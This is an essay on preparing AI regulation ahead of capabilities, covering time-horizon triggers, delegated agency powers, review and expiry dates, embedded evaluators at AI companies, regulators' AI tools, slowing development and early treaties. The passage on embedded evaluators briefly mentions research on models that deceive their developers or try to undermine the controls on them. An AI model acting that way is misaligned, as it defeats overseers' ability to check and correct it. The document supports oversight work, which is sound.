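Suppose a government wants a rule in force before AI models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The text is ready, but the rule takes 12 months to activate because the agency has to hire inspectors and companies have to prepare. The time horizon keeps growing during those 12 months, so the trigger must be lower than 160 hours. With a doubling time of T months, the formula for growth during a delay gives

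trigger = 160 hours / 2^(12/T)

| | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Trigger | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| Time for models to go from 27 to 160 hours | 9 months | 18 months |

By November 2026, the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. If horizons grow at the faster rate, these models have already passed the trigger, and a government that began activating the rule that month would finish almost three months late, when models had a horizon of about 270 hours. If horizons grow at the slower rate, the government could wait another six months before starting.

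A rule based on the wrong doubling time can therefore be ready months too late or too early. If the government assumes 7 months and the true figure is 3.6, models go from the 49-hour trigger to 160 hours in about six months. The rule then arrives six months late, when models are at about 490 hours. If the government instead sets the trigger at 16 hours and the true doubling time is 7 months, the rule is ready 11 months early.

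METR's published horizon could also be wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated. If it is too low by that much, models have a true horizon of 37 hours when the published number reaches 16, and the rule comes about four months late at the faster rate. A cautious government could lower the trigger to 7 hours to allow for this. But if METR's figure is too high by the same factor, the true horizon is only 3 hours when the 7-hour trigger goes off, almost nine months earlier than necessary. These errors matter because the danger depends on what models can actually do. If the government cared only about METR's published number reaching 160, a constant error would cancel out.

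Both triggers are also set at levels that are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR considered its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Nguyen and Fithian had no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours. Published estimates can also miss the best models. If companies use a new model internally for three months before releasing it, at the faster rate their internal models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the models outsiders can test.

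Shortening the activation period helps more than improving the estimate of the doubling time. If the agency hired its inspectors in advance and could activate the rule in three months, the trigger would be 90 hours at the faster rate and 119 hours at the slower one. The government could then set the trigger at 90 hours without much risk of acting far too early, although METR would need tests that can measure horizons that long.

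### Powers delegated to an agency

In the early 1980s, chemists in the United States sold drugs that were legal because they differed by a few atoms from the ones the law listed. By the time officials added a drug to the list, the chemists were selling another. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily, with 30 days' notice, if it posed an imminent danger to public safety. Congress set the purpose, the test for a ban and the time limit, and let officials choose the chemicals.

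The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used this power in 1985 to ban MDMA (ecstasy). Federal appeals courts then overturned convictions because the Attorney General had never formally delegated the power to the DEA. The Supreme Court upheld the general arrangement in 1991, but the agency still had to list drugs one at a time while chemists kept inventing new ones. In 2018 it temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to the painkiller fentanyl, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. New variants became rarer after 2018, though deaths from ordinary illegal fentanyl kept rising for several years.

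The DEA's experience supports delegation fairly well. A temporary ban took weeks, while Congress needed seven years to make the class-wide ban permanent. But the agency could act quickly only once it knew about a substance, and a small legal mistake undid its early work. A ban on a whole class can also cover harmless chemicals that might have become useful medicines.

The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold is a delegated power of the same kind. American agencies would have more trouble getting such a power by reinterpreting an old statute. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and whether to limit the training of advanced AI models would almost certainly be such a question. Congress would therefore have to grant the power explicitly before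 an agency needed it.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A legislature that expects a law to become outdated can schedule a time to reconsider it. In 1998 the US Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, but told the Library of Congress to consider exemptions every three years. The library granted two in 2000 and more than a dozen in 2018, as people found legitimate reasons to get around the locks on phones, cars and medical devices.

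These reviews sometimes produced bad results. In 2012 the library declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones so they could change networks. More than 100,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature because the law ends if nobody renews it, but that can be dangerous when the law protects people. From 2007 the US government inspected high-risk chemical plants to make sure terrorists couldn't easily steal from them or attack them. When the programme needed renewal in July 2023, one senator blocked the bill, and inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 plants. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it. A review date that keeps the old rule in force until somebody changes it would have avoided this, though the rule might then never be updated.

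Fixed review dates also work less well for technologies that change quickly. At the latest rate for AI, models' horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold between reviews. Even with a yearly review like California's, they would grow tenfold. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a review on a fixed date or after a trigger, whichever comes first.

### Standing staff with access to developers

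Government examiners work in the offices of large American banks all year. They know each bank's systems and staff before anything goes wrong, and they have legal power to see its records. But examiners can know about a bank's problems and still fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

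In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a similar arrangement for AI companies. Outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its models or how staff respond to a warning.

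Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports (Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). For an earlier review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, but it removed nothing.

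Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, and the report noted any redactions that were important to METR's conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed went deeper into the company's plans and methods, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Companies seem most likely to remove evidence when evaluators study the questions that matter most to competitors.

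OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are much narrower than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail:

- The work lasts six weeks, starting in early December, and covers OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
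- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.
- Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish nothing about such models.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

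The ban on publishing anything about internal models is the most serious of these limits. A company's internal models can be months ahead of the ones it sells, and the public would learn about a dangerous model only if the committee or OpenAI chose to tell them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

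Apollo Research got more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Those conversations are mostly limited to people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet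 Altman's pledge.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank examiners because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. He is right about the authority, since an AI company can end its agreement with an evaluator but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Evaluators can still be useful, though. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which few people outside the company could have done.

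Governments could give evaluators the authority they lack, or hire their own. The EU and Britain have started to build such teams, but they draw on the same small group of specialists. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### AI tools for regulators

If AI speeds up the work of companies, it might also speed up the work of the people who oversee them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already regulates roughly 35,500 firms, and the government plans to make it responsible for checking about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to signs of market abuse. The agents would search a billion rows of trading data a day and pass suspicious cases to its staff.

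The FCA's project is too new to have a track record, but an older Dutch system has one. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and the program counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The program was part of a wider campaign against fraud in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Many had to repay sums they couldn't afford, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The program flagged suspects faster than officials could check them properly, and the officials trusted it too much.

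Tools that monitor firms help regulators notice problems sooner, but making a rule takes much longer than noticing a problem. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules and hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. A language model can write the text of a workplace standard in minutes, but people still have to visit factories to collect the evidence for it. The model could also help officials answer thousands of public comments, though opponents of a rule can use the same software to write thousands more.

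*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that procurement rules and concerns about data privacy may keep officials from using the best models when they most need them. Removing those obstacles now is among the cheapest ways for a government to prepare. Governments also need people who can tell when a model is wrong.

### Slowing development itself

A government can also keep its procedures as they are and try to lengthen the technology's doubling time. If AI developers slowed down enough to return the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7, models would take 18 months instead of nine to go from a 27-hour horizon to a 160-hour one. The 12-month rule would then arrive in time.

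Slowing a technology is easiest when the people who would have to stop want to, as the biologists at Asilomar did. Rivals have managed it only briefly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but none was bound to continue the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests.

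If only one country slows research, the work may just move elsewhere. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. Chesterman (2026) says in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the United States fell behind in the field as a result. California voters approved $3 billion of state money for the research in 2004, and other countries continued theirs.

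In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Amodei's 2026 proposal is more practical because it deals with verification. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to slow down. The publishing limits are a problem for this plan too, because a company deciding whether to slow down would want to know that its competitors had done the same, and if the evidence stayed secret, it would have to trust the evaluators. Still, a trusted evaluator's word is better than a competitor's, and companies would be unlikely to let rivals inspect them.

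### Treaties made before anyone used the technology

Governments opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the first crewed Moon landing. The treaty, which came into force in October 1967, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids any country to claim territory on the Moon.

Several things made agreement easy. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could have broken the main rules at the time, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit, so neither gave up much. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, and each preferred sharing it to letting the other own it. No company had invested in mining it. Even so, in 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead into space but would come down before completing an orbit, which arguably kept it within the treaty.

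The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is narrower. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. By then the United States had been developing portable laser weapons and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army relied on them yet. The Red Cross had campaigned against blinding as a method of war, and soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy. The protocol also allowed the lasers that armies depended on for measuring distance and guiding bombs. It came into force in 1998, and no country is known to have used a banned laser widely since.

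These treaties show that governments can act without waiting for victims. Chesterman tends to understate this when he argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. His examples, such as the United Nations, were much larger projects. A narrow ban on something nobody yet depends on seems to need far less pressure.

Advanced AI has few of these advantages, because hundreds of millions of people already use it and companies have invested enormous sums in it. A country also can't easily tell from outside what a rival's models can do. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in a book reviewed by Chesterman, doubts that bans on AI techniques can work, since the same technique has both civilian and military uses. He finds bans on specific harmful uses more promising, such as a ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that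 humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is only a statement, with no inspections, but neither side wanted AI to control those decisions, much as neither superpower had wanted bombs in orbit.

### What cannot be left until later

AI may soon be able to do much of this preparation itself, in which case a government could save effort by waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this objection seriously because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They agree that some work should wait. Searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect late in the period of rapid change.

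In their view, preparation can't wait if the problem will arrive before an AI that can help solve it. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the better AI that came later.

Preparation also can't wait if the opportunity to act will close. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and later governments may find them hard to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the last major agreement on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any change, and expects important new ones by about 2027. Other opportunities close once people know who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share power. Before that, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so each could agree to share.

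Another reason to start early is that negotiating a treaty, training officials and replacing a leader can take years, and better AI might not speed them up much. Finally, some early work brings useful AI help sooner or gives more people access to it. For example, a government can remove restrictions on its own use of AI.

The test depends partly on the forecast that superintelligence will arrive and do what people want, but the point about time lags holds without that forecast. Even if AI improved slowly, an agency with no inspectors would need to recruit and train them before it could enforce anything. For the methods above, the test suggests that hiring staff, gaining access to companies and negotiating between governments should start first. The wording of technical rules can wait the longest, since AI may soon draft it well.

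### If an early rule aims at the wrong target

Anyone who regulates a technology before it matures has to guess what it will do. In 1984, when few Americans had used a network, Congress passed the computer crime law that became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Chesterman points out that, read literally, the Act made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, 37 years after the original law.

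This objection is strong against methods that fix the content of a rule, such as a trigger tied to one measure or a treaty that names one weapon, but much weaker against methods that only build capacity and set procedures. If the EU had hired 100 AI engineers in 2021 and postponed its definitions, it would have lost little when chatbots arrived, because the engineers could have started studying them. The definition of AI in its 2021 draft, however, had to be renegotiated.

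Flexibility also has drawbacks. Companies can't plan around a power that an agency may use however it likes, and a new government can easily redirect staff who have no fixed duties. Within two years of the Bletchley Park summit, both Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes and dropped the word "safety". People can also know all they need to and still fail to act, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. With a fixed rule, everyone can at least see when someone has broken it.

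Fixed content is the better choice when the harm is specific and an agreement would be hard to get later, as with blinding lasers. Nobody can yet describe most of AI's possible harms that precisely. Governments can still fix some duties whose value depends little on how the technology develops, such as reporting serious incidents, keeping records and letting inspectors see internal models. These duties may turn out to create only needless paperwork for companies, but if a problem does arise, they let an agency learn of it months sooner. The agency would still need the legal power to act.
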